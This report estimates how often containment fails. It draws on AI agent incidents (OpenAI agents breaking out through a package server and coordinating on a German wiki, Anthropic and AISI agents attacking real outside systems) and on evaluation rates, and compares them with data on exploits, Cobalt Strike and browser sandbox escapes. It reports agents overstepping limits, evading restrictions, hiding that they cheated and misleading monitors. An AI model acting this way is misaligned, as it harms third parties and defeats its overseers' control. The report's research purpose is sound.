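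The affected runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so one agent's misconduct could increase the number of affected runs.

### The German wiki and other public sites

A separate group of OpenAI agents were allowed to use the web, but OpenAI's restrictions were meant to stop them from posting to it. The agents got around this and exchanged messages on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. They shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions.

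In late August, outside researchers searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a public wiki, Reuters reported. The edits spanned six weeks, and the agents signed them with 3,700 names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The earliest test edits date from 11 May.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks without disclosing it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity did not belong in the Hugging Face report because it was unrelated. The two cases involved different agents and restrictions. But agents began leaving notes on the package server on 12 May, the day after the first wiki edits, so the same behavior appeared in two of OpenAI's environments at almost the same time. OpenAI attributes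 the notes on the package server to training that taught models to work in groups. That could also explain the wiki edits, but OpenAI has not established a common cause.

Researchers soon reported more sites. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period covered in the original report. Volunteers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds consist of a few posts that nobody has linked to a particular company, and much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). These finds are too uncertain to include in a strict count of escapes.

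The evidence for later cases is stronger. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, confirmed that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. Three of the researchers who found the German wiki activity also reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said that since a breach of Australia's Medicare system, the company had added monitoring that let staff stop training if models went online in forbidden ways. Willison's running list of such incidents includes all three.

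The same list includes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. Anthropic had described the activity without naming the site. Its wider scan ruled out only incidents at least as severe as the four it had found, so the applications do not necessarily contradict it.

### Missing boundaries and broken ones

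A basic check before each test would probably have revealed Irregular's open connection. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An incorrect description gives the model a reason to doubt that the systems it reaches are real.

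A similar check would have been much less likely to protect OpenAI, because even the package server's maker did not know about the flaw. A barrier like OpenAI's is also more likely to fail as models get better at finding and exploiting flaws, which is the skill ExploitGym is designed to measure. OpenAI blocked one route in early July, and its agents found others within days. By contrast, an open connection is a risk even with a less capable model, so the number of such failures depends more on how many environments people set up and how carefully they check them.

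The OpenAI case does not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI's barrier had a weak design even before anyone broke it. The company had deliberately given agents a path to a server with internet access, and had given many of them the same login details. Agents used those details to build the first message board, without exploiting any flaw.

It is hard to say which kind of failure is more common. Most of the incidents involved missing boundaries, but largely because one contractor's fault affected four developers. Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations is more informative. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. At Anthropic, at least, mistakes in setting up boundaries seem to have been more common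 than successful attacks on them.

Difficult or impossible tasks can lead agents to cross both kinds of boundary. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board were among those 198. Two of Anthropic's models looked for targets online after they had trouble reaching the fictional ones. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible within its limits. But AISI's agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so removing impossible tasks would not be enough to prevent misbehavior.

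### Who noticed, and how late

| Incident | Boundary assumed | Missing or broken | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | No internet access beyond the package server | Broken | Hugging Face saw the intrusion, and OpenAI later identified its source | 12 days after agents got back online, 55 after they first did |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Agents could read the web but not post | Broken | OpenAI at an unknown date, then outside researchers | More than three months until the researchers found it |
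| Anthropic, first three incidents | No internet access | Missing | Anthropic's first search | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | No internet access | Missing | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About seven months |
| Google | No internet access | Missing | Apparently Irregular, which notified developers in late July | About two months or more |
| OpenAI and Meta, Irregular tests | No internet access | Missing | Not public | Not public |
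| AISI | Agents would not target real people | Neither, as internet access was intended | AISI's security monitoring | Three days |

Among the cases with a known history, AISI's is the only one in which the organisation running the test recognised the problem while it was happening and before anyone outside had reported it. In the other cases, outsiders or a later search revealed the problem. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular notified its other clients in late July, around the time Anthropic contacted it. A large share of the known incidents might still be unknown if Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion on its own systems.

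Some of the affected organisations noticed nothing. The software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn of the attack until its search in July. So a victim can stop an attack without learning that an AI developer's test caused it.

Developers often knew about an incident before the public did. Google knew about the Gemini incidents in July but confirmed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. According to Willison, Google had not considered them worth disclosing, because the model had caused no harm and had stopped once it determined that the companies were real. By that standard, a developer would not disclose an escape through a failed network boundary if the model then stopped by itself.

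## How long exploits and restricted tools stay contained

Calculating a failure rate requires records of both the software that stayed contained and the software that got out, and few owners of secret software publish either. The best available data come from a private collection of exploits, but they measure something slightly different from containment.

### RAND's 207 exploits

For their RAND study, Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a private group that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. They gave the group the pseudonym BUSBY. Ablon told CyberScoop (*Zero-day study*) that the records came through "a commercial research connection" and that the collection was very similar to what a government might hold.

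The 207 exploits date from 2002 to 2016 and attack products from 64 suppliers, most often Microsoft and Linux. BUSBY bought about 4 percent of the flaws from outsiders and found the rest itself. Ablon and Bogart checked whether the flaw behind each exploit had become public by March 2016, and more than half had not. Some were hard to classify. For example, a software maker sometimes unknowingly removed a flaw while rewriting code, so the exploit still worked on older versions.

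Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers apply when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It treats each exploit that was still secret as having lasted at least as long as it had so far. Averaging the ages at which flaws became public would have left out the ones that had stayed secret longest.

The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from the day BUSBY found the flaw. The study also gives a range of 5.39 to 8.84 years, which must be the uncertainty in that average. The study describes the range as the likely life of any given exploit, but individual exploits varied far more. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

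An owner could not have predicted which exploits would last. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant link between how long an exploit lasted and the type of flaw or the product it attacked, though their sample may have been too small to show one. The exploits BUSBY bought lasted only 1.4 years on average, possibly because more people already knew about them, but there were only about eight of these exploits (4 percent of 207).

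### What the 5.7 percent means

Ablon and Bogart calculated their yearly figure by dividing the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, they counted and removed the flaws in BUSBY's stock that had become public, then added new finds during the next interval. The published rate is the median across all intervals.

| Length of interval | Median share found by others | Standard deviation |
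|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% | 5.3 percentage points |
| One year | 5.76%, usually quoted as 5.7% | 6.79 percentage points |
| 14 years | 40% | None, as there is only one interval |

The yearly figure looks too low beside the survival data. At a steady 5.7 percent a year, a stock would take about five years to lose a quarter of its exploits, but BUSBY's exploits reached that point about a year and a half after discovery. This is partly because losses were very uneven, as the large standard deviation shows, and a median gives no extra weight to the worst years. As published flaws are removed, the stock also consists increasingly of survivors. Flaws that became public often did so within their first year, so an owner with mostly new exploits would probably lose them faster than 5.7 percent a year.

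The 40 percent figure is the share of the whole collection that had become public by the end. BUSBY found many of those flaws long after 2002, so the figure does not show how likely an exploit is to become public if someone holds it for 14 years.

### Finding a flaw is not stealing a tool

All these figures measure independent discovery, not leaks. If a spy had copied BUSBY's entire collection in 2010 and told nobody, every number in the study would be the same. In *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article about how the US government decides which flaws to disclose, Clary (2017) points out that the study does not address the theft of hacking tools, although theft makes stockpiling riskier.

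The theft of an exploit can look like an independent rediscovery of the flaw it uses. Microsoft fixed the EternalBlue flaw, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but anyone who saw only the fix might have assumed that a researcher had found the flaw independently.

When a stranger finds the same flaw, the owner is no longer the only one who knows about it, but no copy of the owner's exploit has left its control. The stranger still has to write their own, which took BUSBY a median of 22 days.

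The study's rediscovery rate misses the cases that worry governments most. Ablon told CyberScoop that the researchers could count only discoveries that became public, so a hostile state might have secretly found some of the "unknown" flaws. The true overlap between rival agencies could therefore be higher than 5.7 percent a year. Clary notes that it could also be lower, because agencies with different needs may look for flaws in different software.

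The survival data are more useful for judging the consequences of a theft. An exploit for an unpublished flaw can work for years, so a thief who keeps quiet about it may be able to use it for a long time.

### A higher rate from reported flaws

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the bug records of four products for flaws that different people had reported separately. They found that at least two independent parties had discovered 12.7 percent of the more than 2,600 flaws examined, compared with earlier estimates of 1 to 9 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android.

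These rates depend heavily on what counts as a duplicate. Herr and Schneier acknowledged two mistakes within weeks of publishing the first version of their paper (*What You See Is What You Get*, 2017). One concerned Chrome's database, where many apparent duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. An interim table by Herr, Ablon and colleagues put Chrome's rate at 6.2 percent. The revised paper gives 10.8 percent, based on a manual check of the records, but Google's testing system can still count as one of the two discoverers.

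The 12.7 percent is the share of flaws with a second discoverer at any point in the records, while RAND's 5.7 percent is a yearly rate, so the two figures don't show that rediscovery is about twice as common as RAND found. The 12.7 percent is closer in form to RAND's 40 percent. It is much lower, but RAND followed its flaws for longer. Google also normally fixes a Chrome flaw once someone reports it, which leaves little to rediscover.

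RAND measured time from the day BUSBY privately found a flaw, while Herr and colleagues measured it from the first report to the software's maker. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of that report.

The studies also differ in who was looking for flaws. Every flaw in the Herr study had at least one finder willing to report it, so the sample leaves out any flaw that only secretive groups knew about. Many of the people who search Chrome for flaws do so for rewards and are likely to look in similar places. Ablon and Bogart suspected that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different methods, which would make overlap with public researchers less common.

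Herr and colleagues also made a rough calculation using stolen tools. Other attackers were already known to have one of the five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, a rate of 20 percent. The researchers advised readers to be sceptical of this figure because nobody outside the NSA knows how much of the agency's stock the leak represented.

Both studies may now understate how quickly people rediscover flaws. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reported that different attackers and researchers seemed to be finding the same flaws more often, though Google could not measure the rate. AI has since become much better at finding flaws. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) expected AI to speed up discovery for both attackers and defenders.

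### Cobalt Strike and the attempt to undo a leak

Cobalt Strike provides more direct evidence about limits on who can possess a tool, because its owner, the US company Fortra, has tracked unauthorised copies. The program, first developed in 2012, lets security teams simulate an attack on their own organisation. Fortra vets buyers before selling them a licence. But criminals get pirated copies of older versions from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

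In 2021, criminals used a pirated copy in a ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service. They took over more than 80 percent of its computer system and forced the organisation of more than 100,000 people offline. Microsoft later reported that hackers had used pirated copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years.

In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, began a joint campaign against the pirated copies. Microsoft had previously focused on disrupting the servers behind particular malware families. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes the new campaign as larger and more complex because the partners had to remove illegal copies of one tool from servers worldwide.

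By March 2025 they had seized more than 200 internet domains. Police from several countries joined the effort in July 2024, in an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. It flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries and took down 593 of them, or 86 percent.

Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild fell by 80 percent over two years. The average time between detecting a copy and taking it down fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. These figures, from March 2025, are the latest Fortra has published.

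Fortra reports the 80 percent fall without giving the number of copies at the start or the end. The figure also covers only copies that someone observed. Taking a server offline does not delete the file from its operator's other computers, so many more copies may exist than Fortra can see. Some of the decline could also be due to criminals hiding their servers better or switching to other tools.

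Fortra and its partners therefore seem to have regained some control over who uses the program, but unauthorized people still have copies. Keeping even this much control takes constant work. Fortra keeps sending notices until a hosting company removes a copy, then watches the site in case the copy returns. It also updates the program's security to make new versions harder to copy.

Few owners of leaked software could do the same. Attackers normally control Cobalt Strike through internet servers that investigators can find, but someone who runs leaked model weights on a private computer gives investigators nothing comparable to look for.

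### Yearly counts of broken isolation

Browsers run each website's code in a sandbox, and cloud companies use virtual machines to keep customers apart. The builders of these systems explicitly promise containment, so an attack that breaks out shows that their assumption failed. Google's annual reviews of zero-days that attackers have used include some of these breakouts.

*A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) counted 14 zero-days in Chromium, the software Chrome is built on, and classed two as sandbox escapes. Google's review of 2022 gave no separate figure for escapes. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) listed 19 browser zero-days for 2023, and Google later described two flaws from that year as sandbox escapes. CyberInsider mentions one sandbox escape for 2024, which attackers used against users of the Firefox and Tor browsers. Charrier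 and colleagues describe five for 2025.

| Year | All zero-days, first count | Later count | Browser zero-days | Browser sandbox escapes identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58 | 106 | 26 | At least 2 |
| 2022 | 41 | 63 | 15 | No figure |
| 2023 | 97 | 100 | 19 | At least 2 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 | 11 | At least 1 |
| 2025 | 90 | None yet | Fewer than 9 | At least 5 |

The count of 106 exploited zero-days for 2021 comes from Stone and Sadowski (2024), *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*. The revised total for 2022 is from Paganini (2025), *Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws*, and the totals for 2023 and 2024 are from Charrier and colleagues. The browser figure for 2024 is from SOCRadar, a security company.

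The total for 2021 nearly doubled after publication, largely because Google combined its records with those of Mandiant, a security company it had bought. The original count of 58 was already more than twice the 25 found in 2020. Stone thought better detection and disclosure explained most of that rise. Twelve of the 58 would probably have been missing if Apple and Google's Android team had not started disclosing which flaws attackers had used.

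The apparent jump in sandbox escapes in 2025 may also be due to better detection. An attacker who takes over a web page usually needs further exploits to get out of the sandbox and control the device, and researchers often find only part of the sequence. In 2023, for example, Google found a Chrome exploit on a Windows computer but never recovered the rest of the sequence, which may well have included an uncounted escape. Charrier and colleagues say researchers recovered more complete sequences in 2025 than in earlier years.

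All five escapes in 2025 involved parts of the operating system or hardware underneath the browser sandbox, and none relied on a flaw in the sandbox's own general code. A sandbox's builder therefore depends on components that other companies make, much as OpenAI depended on the package server that its agents broke through.

There is less evidence about virtual machines. In March 2025, VMware, whose software is widely used to run them, disclosed three zero-days. The security company Rapid7 (2025) judged that an attacker who already controlled a virtual machine could combine them to reach the software that runs it. CISA added all three to its list of flaws that attackers have used.

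Someone may have been able to escape VMware ESXi virtual machines for more than a year by then. A set of attack tools for the escape contained dates from February 2024, according to Mishcon de Reya's *VMware ESXi zero day exploits over 30000 instances at risk*. By February 2026, after VMware had fixed the flaws, criminals were using one of them in ransomware attacks, according to Security Affairs' *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware attacks*.

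### The exposure figures that are missing

Google's reviews count flaws rather than attacks. Attackers might have used a flaw once, against a single journalist, or in thousands of break-ins, and the three VMware flaws together form only one escape route. Calculating a rate of containment failure would require the number of successful breakouts and an estimate of how many went undetected.

Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times hostile code got into a sandbox or virtual machine and tried to escape. Nobody publishes that figure, and failed attempts may leave little trace. Hours of browsing would be easier to estimate, but escapes per hour wouldn't show how often containment fails under attack. Almost all browsing involves no escape attempt, so the hourly rate would be tiny even if every serious attempt succeeded.

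Mishcon de Reya mentions more than 30,000 exposed VMware systems that attackers could have targeted. The escape worked only for someone who had already taken control of a virtual machine, and the number of systems where that had happened is unknown.

The existing data do support a cruder rate, the share of years with a known escape. Google's reviews identify escapes from Chrome's sandbox in 2021, 2023 and 2025, so attackers broke out in at least three of those five years. Chrome has a large security team and a huge number of users, so a builder with fewer resources has little reason to expect a sandbox to hold for long. But a yearly rate is of little use for predicting whether a particular program will get out.

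### Which data come closest to a containment rate

The four datasets rank as follows by how closely they measure a builder's boundary failing:

1. Google's counts of isolation failures. Each sandbox escape is a case of software crossing a boundary that its builder had stated, but there is no matching count of attempts.
2. The Cobalt Strike figures. Copies clearly reached people whom Fortra had not approved. However, the figures follow the clean-up of one product and do not show how often restricted tools leak.
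3. RAND's exploit study. It has a known stock and a known period, which the others lack, but it counts the discovery of flaws and would miss a secret theft entirely.
4. The study by Herr and colleagues. It has the largest sample, but someone had already told the software's maker about every flaw in it, so there was no longer an owner trying to keep the flaw secret.

The ranking by denominator would be very different, with RAND first and Google's counts near the bottom. An intelligence agency or exploit company could combine the strengths of RAND's and Google's data by keeping an inventory of its tools, as RAND did, and recording which ones outsiders had copied. That record would still omit any thefts the organization hadn't noticed, and the CIA failed to notice one for a year. Clary doubts that a reliable account of such thefts exists outside the intelligence agencies.

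## Controlled tests of how often AI agents cross a stated boundary

Testers of AI agents choose the tasks, set the boundary and record every run, so unlike the makers of browser sandboxes, they know how many opportunities for failure there were.

### Cheating in the UK institute's evaluations

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach a goal by an unintended route. The models had to find flags in simulated networks, under rules that limited what they could attack, and nobody prompted them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

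- GPT-5.4: 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs)
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6 percent
- GPT-5.5: 11.4 percent
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1 percent
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8 percent

AISI's rates include more than attempted escapes. AISI counted agents that attacked a system other than their target, which clearly tried to cross a limit on what they could reach. It also counted agents that looked up the answer online, which may have broken only a rule about how to solve the task. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because it found the attempts with an automated monitor, which may have missed some.

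Asking the models whether they had cheated would have produced a much less accurate count, because they did not reliably admit it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time. In 87 percent of the cases where Opus 4.7 cheated, it left no written reasoning for doing so, according to The Decoder.

AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and suspects that training methods matter more. Five models from two developers are too few to settle that. One case suggests that the task matters. In an evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

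### Anthropic's simulated incidents

After its own incidents, Anthropic built simulations to see how often its models would behave similarly. An automated auditor builds the simulated environment and tries to elicit misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model can solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious file, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. In another scenario, the model gets a coding task that it cannot finish without probing or breaking its sandbox.

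| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try. The models also rank differently in the sandbox and hacking scenarios. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary but took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. How often a model crosses boundaries evidently depends on the scenario, so one test can't measure it.

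In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, none of the eight models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs.

These rates are hard to interpret mainly because the models were in a simulation and said so. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but reasoned that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after calling their surroundings simulated, so they might behave better if they thought a system was real. But a model can be wrong about whether a system is real, as Mythos 5 was. Anthropic adds that its auditor probably raises the rates, and that it doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear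 permissions arise in ordinary use.

AISI's incident offers a rough comparison from the real internet. Nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent) involved unsanctioned action, as did one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates are far below 82 percent, but nobody was trying to provoke those agents, and some of them had a task they could solve within the rules. The nine runs were also not fully independent.

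### Tasks with no permitted solution

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents obey a stated limit when doing so prevents them from finishing a task. It contains 30 security tasks in which the flag always lies behind a boundary. Eight models tried each task with no limits, and then again with instructions that prohibited a step needed to reach the flag. Any agent that submitted the flag under those instructions had therefore crossed the boundary, so no one had to interpret its behaviour.

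This happened in 227 of 1,440 restricted runs, or 16 percent. An AI judge then read the other runs and marked 331 more as violations, bringing the total to 39 percent. In most of these 331, the agent had tried something forbidden without getting the flag. In 46, it had found the flag by a forbidden route but not handed it in. A human expert checked 100 of the judged runs and found that the judge had missed no violations, but that 14 of the 50 runs it had marked as violations were not. Correcting for that error lowers the total to about 32 percent.

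Before correction, the rates ranged from 13 percent for Trinity Large Thinking to 66 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Trinity's low rate is not very reassuring, because the model solved only 12 percent of the tasks even without restrictions and may often have been unable to reach the boundary. Claude Opus 4.8's rate is more informative, because the model solved 81 percent of the unrestricted tasks, more than Sonnet 4.6, but crossed the boundary in only 30 percent of restricted runs.

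Caldwell and colleagues regard their rates as upper bounds for tasks that also have a permitted solution, because an agent that can succeed within the rules has less reason to break them.

OpenAI made a similar test from the hardest ExploitGym problems by planting a second, easier flag in a system that the agents had no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted system in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, even though it solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3 percent of runs.

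### How instructions change the rate

AISI tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The system card reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when it had not been told whether the internet was off limits. When it was told more explicitly that the internet was off limits, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 percent).

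This is relevant to AISI's real incident, in which agents had no explicit rule about the open internet. OpenAI notes that the prompt did name the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. An explicit rule about the open internet might have prevented much of the behaviour, though a simulation cannot establish that.

Anthropic found a similar effect when it replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, starting shortly before the attack. The model acted against the real company's system in about 69 percent of replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Instructions that allowed stopping without penalty also helped. With them, Anthropic's internal research model abandoned its task in every replay that began when its original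 target went down.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless everyday requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which an agent did something the user had not authorised. In one set of paired tests, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when it was given a statement of what the user had permitted, but it overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs without one. A test that spells out every limit may therefore show that an agent can follow a list without showing that it can infer what its user would allow.

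The software around a model also had a large effect. Qu and colleagues found rates of 0.2 to 4.5 percent with OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, and 5.4 to 27.7 percent with three products that were more permissive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the product. But asking before continuing evidently does not make a framework safe with every model and task. *SNARE* (2026), which used scenarios designed to provoke such behaviour, recorded its highest rate, 57.2 percent, with OpenHands running GLM-5. Its average across 20 combinations of product and model was 19.5 percent.

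Many of these unauthorised actions, such as deleting a backup file, stay on the user's own machine. They are evidence of how well agents respect limits, but they should not count as escapes.

### Newer models and results of zero

A score of zero on one test does not necessarily mean that a model respects boundaries. Astra left OpenAI's planted system alone every time, but attacked forbidden targets in 12 percent of AISI's first set of runs. OpenAI warns that its zero comes from two planted services in unusually difficult exercises. Mythos 5.1 scored zero in Anthropic's sandbox scenario, but Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

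Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said the drop from high rates to almost none looked like "whack-a-mole / papering over specific problems", Transformer reports. OpenAI replies in part that it built several of the tests after Astra's training and did not train the model on copies of the planted-flag exercise. This makes it less likely that Astra memorised particular tests, but AISI's result supports Greenblatt's doubt about how far the improvement extends.

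Rates in ordinary work are much lower for both models. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company and had each model produce a new final turn, with simulated responses from its tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135 percent of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063 percent for Astra. Sol's rate on the planted-flag test, 55.4 percent, was about 400 times as high. The two tests count different behaviour, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of difficulty alone, but it does show that applying the 55.4 percent to everyday use would be very misleading.

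### A simulation of five events

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, by Ozer, Erenay and Berber, takes a different approach and runs no AI agents at all. It is a Monte Carlo study, meaning that a computer repeats a chain of chance events many times and counts the outcomes. A simulated run becomes an incident only if all five of these events occur:

1. The agent takes a prohibited shortcut to improve its score.
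2. It gets outside its assigned environment.
3. It obtains usable access there.
4. It keeps that access long enough to continue.
5. Monitoring and authorisation checks fail to stop it before it affects an outside system.

For each run, the computer draws values for the agent's capability, the pressure to score well, the difficulty of the task and the strength of the controls. Formulas turn these values into the probability of each event, given that the earlier events have happened. The researchers simulated 100,000 runs for each set of controls.

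| Controls | Simulated incidents | Rate | Reduction from weak controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weak | 2,498 | 2.5% | |
| Strong network isolation only | 1,868 | 1.9% | 25% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1,093 | 1.1% | 56% |
| All strong (layered) | 301 | 0.3% | 88% |

Layered controls work well because the probabilities multiply. Five events with a 48 percent chance each would all occur in about 2.5 percent of runs. Cutting each chance to 31 percent would lower that to about 0.3 percent, even though no single control improved dramatically.

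Ozer and colleagues chose all the inputs themselves, without using data on real agents, and say that the percentages have meaning only within the model. The study therefore compares safeguards under a set of assumptions and does not estimate how often incidents happen. To test those assumptions, the researchers varied every coefficient by up to 25 percent, 300 times. Layered controls always had the lowest rate and weak controls the highest.

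That check left the model's structure unchanged, and the structure helps explain why monitoring beats isolation, since monitoring affects two of the five events and isolation only one. In Anthropic's real incidents, however, proper isolation would probably have been enough on its own. The model also leaves out ways an agent can weaken a control. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, but about 50 percent once researchers removed the written reasoning that had misled the monitor.

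### From a conditional rate to an overall one

A crossing rate from a hard or impossible task is a conditional rate: it applies only to runs with that kind of task, and usually only when there is something outside the boundary to reach. To estimate how often an agent will reach an outside system through an open connection, one also needs to know how often connections are open and how often tasks are that hard:

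Overall rate = chance the boundary is open × [share of impossible tasks × crossing rate on them + share of other tasks × crossing rate on those]

Suppose, for illustration, that a connection is open by mistake in one run in 100, and that a fifth of tasks are impossible. If an agent crosses an open boundary in 30 percent of impossible tasks and 1 percent of others, it will cross in 6.8 percent of runs with an open connection, and in about one in 1,500 runs overall. Applying the 30 percent rate to every task would give one in 333, which is more than four times too high.

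The calculation works only if every rate applies to the same conditions. Using separate averages could give too low an answer, because the same careless preparation can both leave a connection open and make a task impossible. For example, in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 incident, the connection was open, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable, and a configuration error kept the model from ending the task. The crossing rate must also come from agents with the same instructions, because one sentence changed Astra's behaviour so much.

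An estimate for a closed boundary must also include the chance that the agent breaks through it. To do so, the agent has to be willing to try and has to find a flaw it can exploit. Anthropic deliberately made the exploits in its Hugging Face simulation simple, so the result shows whether models would attempt such an attack but gives little evidence of whether they could defeat a well-built barrier.

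Anthropic's original review, with its six runs in 141,006, comes closest to measuring the overall rate directly. But Anthropic has not said how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection or how many had an impossible task. With those two numbers, outsiders could begin to check the simulated crossing rates against what happened on real systems.

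## Turning a list of failures into a rate

Suppose the public knows of ten leaked hacking tools. The list of leaks would look the same whether their owners had 12 such tools or 10,000, but the failure rate would be 83 percent in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second.

Stuxnet, EternalBlue and LLaMA are well known because they got out. A list of such cases suffers from selection bias because it leaves out the tools that stayed secret, which outsiders don't know about. For example, about 40 percent of the exploits in BUSBY's private collection relied on flaws that other people had made public. An outsider could have known about only those flaws, and would have counted every one as a failure.

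The list also lacks failures that stayed secret, such as a theft by a spy who published nothing. Omitting them makes containment look better than it is, while omitting successes has the opposite effect. The list alone can't show which effect is larger.

### Events over exposure

As a formula, the failure rate is:

λ = failures ÷ exposure

If the rate stays constant and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure during a further exposure t is:

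P(at least one failure) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Two leaks in 40 tool-years, for instance, give a rate of 0.05 per tool-year. At that rate, an owner who keeps one tool for ten years has a 39 percent chance of at least one leak. Multiplying 0.05 by ten gives 0.5, which is the average number of leaks per tool over ten years. That is higher than the chance of a leak because some tools would leak more than once.

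RAND's data can be used to test whether exploits become public at a constant rate. BUSBY kept finding new flaws over the 14 years, so the average exploit was only about six and a half years old when the study ended, going by its yearly counts. Allowing for each exploit's age, a rate of 5.7 percent a year predicts that about 31 percent would be public. The measured share was 40 percent, so 5.7 percent is, if anything, too low. Treating every exploit as 14 years old would raise the prediction to 56 percent and make the rate look too high.

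The study's other figures don't fit a constant 5.7 percent either:

| RAND's figure | Implied chance per year | Implied share public after 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87% per 90 days | 3.5% | 39% |
| 5.7% per year | 5.7% | 56% |
| Average life of 6.9 years | 13.5% | 87% |

The 39 percent in the top row matches the measured 40 percent only by coincidence, since most of the exploits were much less than 14 years old. The 90-day and yearly figures are medians, which can't be added together to get the figure for a longer period. Ablon and Bogart also tried periods of 30 days and one day. Nothing became public in most of those periods, so both medians were zero, and projecting them forward would wrongly imply that exploits never become public.

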